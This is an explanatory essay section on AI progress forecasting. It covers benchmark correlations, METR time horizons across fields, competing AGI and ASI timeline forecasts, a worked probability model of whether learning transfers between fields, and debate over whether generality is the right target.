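Epoch also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. This sum, called the first component, accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest. The second component separated models good at acting on their own, for example by operating a computer, from models better at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at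 the autonomous end, so Epoch called this component "Claudiness".

Epoch offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all the abilities customers want. Epoch cites AlphaGo, which could only play Go, as an example of the contingent kind.

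Correlations between benchmark scores don't show whether improving a model in one domain improves it in others. A child's shoe size and vocabulary also rise together, although neither causes the other. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Comparing models released years apart raises such figures, as Epoch AI warns, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything.

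The common factor may also have weakened. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically to reason. But the later group contained only four models, so the factor would have explained at least a third of the variation whatever their scores were. The 64% figure is therefore weak evidence of how strong the factor is.

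A single scale works less well when it covers people as well as models. In August 2026, researchers added human test-takers to this kind of index and found that they needed four separate abilities instead of one. The best models beat every group of people on scientific knowledge, but experts still beat the models on abstract puzzles. A common factor among models therefore doesn't mean that AI will pass people at everything at about the same time.

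### Time horizons in different fields

METR measures progress in a way that makes fields easier to compare. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself may finish much sooner. If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success is roughly

P = 1 / (1 + e^(β · log₂(t / h)))

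The constant β, about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At that value, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes has a 35% chance of completing a 200-minute task and reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 20 minutes or less.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's self-driving software, which needed a different calculation. The figures are for models available by mid-2025:

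| Field | 50% time horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

Models were much worse at using a computer than at mathematics, but were improving at a similar rate. Closing a 40- to 100-fold gap takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling, which matches METR's estimate of how far computer use lagged behind. Self-driving was improving much more slowly, so its gap with software was growing.

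These results favour neither extreme. AI's abilities rose in every field that METR could measure, but they started from very different levels, and self-driving improved at a very different rate from the rest. METR also warns that it measured few fields in which AI was weak, so it couldn't tell whether AI usually catches up in such fields.

A computer can also score most of these tasks. METR notes that benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and mark, and that developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on anything a computer can mark. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) quotes Wei's "verifier's rule", which holds that the easier a task's results are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. The benchmarks METR used mostly omit the main skills of managers and nurses, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

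Suppose AI improves by 20 points a year on tasks a computer can score and by 5 points on the rest. If computer-scorable tasks make up 90% of a set of benchmarks but only 30% of real work, the average benchmark score rises by 18.5 points a year, while average ability at real work rises by 9.5. Epoch's index and METR's horizons would not show this difference, because they include little of the work that claim (c) is about.

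### Forecasts and what they count as arrival

Forecasters give dates from 2027 to 2050, but for different milestones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, starts with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when the company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

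The project's dates have moved a lot within a year. In December 2025, its model put the Automated Coder in May 2031 and ASI in July 2034, according to 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his own median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that time horizons had grown faster than they expected and that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them.

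Time horizons are an unreliable basis for such dates, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. METR notes that changing one assumption in the project's model, about how much the growth of time horizons speeds up, can move the date from 2028 to 2050. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up and estimate how often the result doubles. If programmers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI, three doublings would raise the result from 0.5 to 4, making them five times as fast.

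The latest change in forecasts came after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of one arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

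The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts a broader question in April and May 2026 and published the answers in June. It defined AGI as a system that does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Metaculus instead uses sets of tests. Its easier question requires one system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The harder question adds a longer Turing test and the assembly of a model car.

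| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | ASI | July 2034 | Representative value from a model with limits on chips and electricity |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None |
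| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, June 2026 | AGI | 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, June 2026 | AGI | 2047 | It arrives before 2100 |

Only the first of these is a date for ASI, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its earlier milestones forward by years. In the December model, ASI came 38 months after the Automated Coder. A gap that short is possible only if automated research fairly quickly produces systems that are also far better than people at negotiation, medicine and everything else. Automated research might not do this, for reasons that include limits on chips and electricity.

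The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers every office job, including those in which results are slow or hard to score, regardless of how AI learns to do them. The panel's date should therefore include the time AI needs to learn those jobs. The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives, so with an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, but those benchmarks mostly cover work that a computer can score.

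Metaculus's questions mostly don't require a system to learn whole occupations. A system could pass every test without being able to run a hospital, so an early date on Metaculus doesn't conflict with a late one from the panel. Differing definitions don't explain all the disagreement, though, since Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project give different probabilities for the same milestone.

### A model of the disputed step

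Reed and Forethought disagree about whether an efficient learning method developed on digital tasks would also work in fields where results are slow or ambiguous. A simple model shows how much this matters. The probabilities below are made up for illustration:

- There is a 50% chance of automated AI research by 2030.
- If that happens and learning methods transfer to other fields, there is a 60% chance of ASI within two years.
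- If that happens but each field needs its own data, the chance of ASI within two years is 5%.

Let w be the probability that learning methods transfer. The chance of automated research by 2030, followed by ASI within two years, is then

P = 0.5 × [0.6w + 0.05(1 − w)] = 0.025 + 0.275w

Someone who gives transfer a 20% chance gets

0.5 × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.5 × 0.16 = 8%

and someone who gives it 80% gets

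0.5 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.5 × 0.49 = 24.5%

These two people disagree only about transfer, but one thinks ASI on this schedule is three times as likely as the other does. Better evidence about automated research wouldn't change that ratio. If both concluded from METR's estimate that automated research by 2030 was 90% likely, their forecasts would rise to 14.4% and 44.1%.

The model also shows how much a narrow result should change a forecast. AlphaZero's success was about equally likely whether or not learning methods transfer to slow and ambiguous fields, so it shouldn't change w. A result changes w only if one view predicted it better than the other. Suppose someone thinks AI had a 60% chance of surpassing expert persuaders by 2026 if learning methods transfer, and a 30% chance if they don't. Starting from w = 20%, that person should move to

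w = 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 33%

and the forecast of ASI rises from 8% to 11.7%. That is a modest change for a surprising result, and it would be smaller still if the models had trained on rated arguments.

The 5% figure depends heavily on the two-year limit. If collecting data for each field took five years, 5% might be about right for a two-year forecast but far too low for a ten-year one. The model also leaves out ASI that arrives without automated research, and it treats transfer as all or nothing, although learning methods might transfer to laboratory work but not to diplomacy.

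### Whether generality is the right thing to forecast

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't aim for general intelligence. They say people seem general only because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but any good chess program beats him, so in their view he is good at chess only by human standards. They propose aiming instead for superhuman adaptable intelligence, which could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and could also do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks.

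Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that works well on all the problems people care about, because most possible problems have no pattern to learn and nobody needs to solve them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that human brains are general in the sense that, given enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

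A more practical argument for specialized systems is that they can devote all their capacity to one task. Stockfish is better at chess than any language model. But general models caught up with AlphaProof at Olympiad mathematics within a year, and Metaculus estimated that software built specially for forecasting gives an advantage equal to only about nine months of progress in general models. Specialists may have an advantage on a fixed task and still be overtaken by general systems that developers improve faster.

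Changing the goal also leaves open the question of transfer. A system that could quickly learn any important job would need a learning method that works where practice is scarce, so the chance of building one depends on much the same uncertainty as w.

The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI doesn't have to achieve generality to be superintelligent. Today's models combine roughly human-level language and reasoning with the speed and memory that computers already had. They can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and work without rest, which no person can do. Smith thinks they may never be much better than thoughtful people at judgement or taste, but that this may not matter much, since people took over the planet despite having worse working memory than chimpanzees.

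The persuasion experiments support part of this view, because the AI's advantage there came mostly from speed. But it matters which skills are superhuman. Calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, and this hasn't put them in a position to control anything. Smith says that to take control of the world, AI would also need lasting autonomy and memory, highly capable robots, and automation of the whole process of making AI. Those conditions include much of what other forecasters are waiting for. Smith's argument is therefore a good reason to expect large effects on science before ASI arrives, but not to say that ASI, as usually defined, is already here.

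Some researchers want to keep AI narrow. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* argues that developers should build powerful tools and avoid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions but pursue no goals of its own. It could know about every field, and only its behavior would be limited. If skill doesn't spread between tasks, restricting a protein-folding program's training is enough to keep it narrow. Pretrained language models are harder to restrict this way, because training them on one task can improve their performance on others. Developers also have a strong reason to use them in fields where practice is scarce, since general training provides knowledge that a specialized system couldn't acquire.
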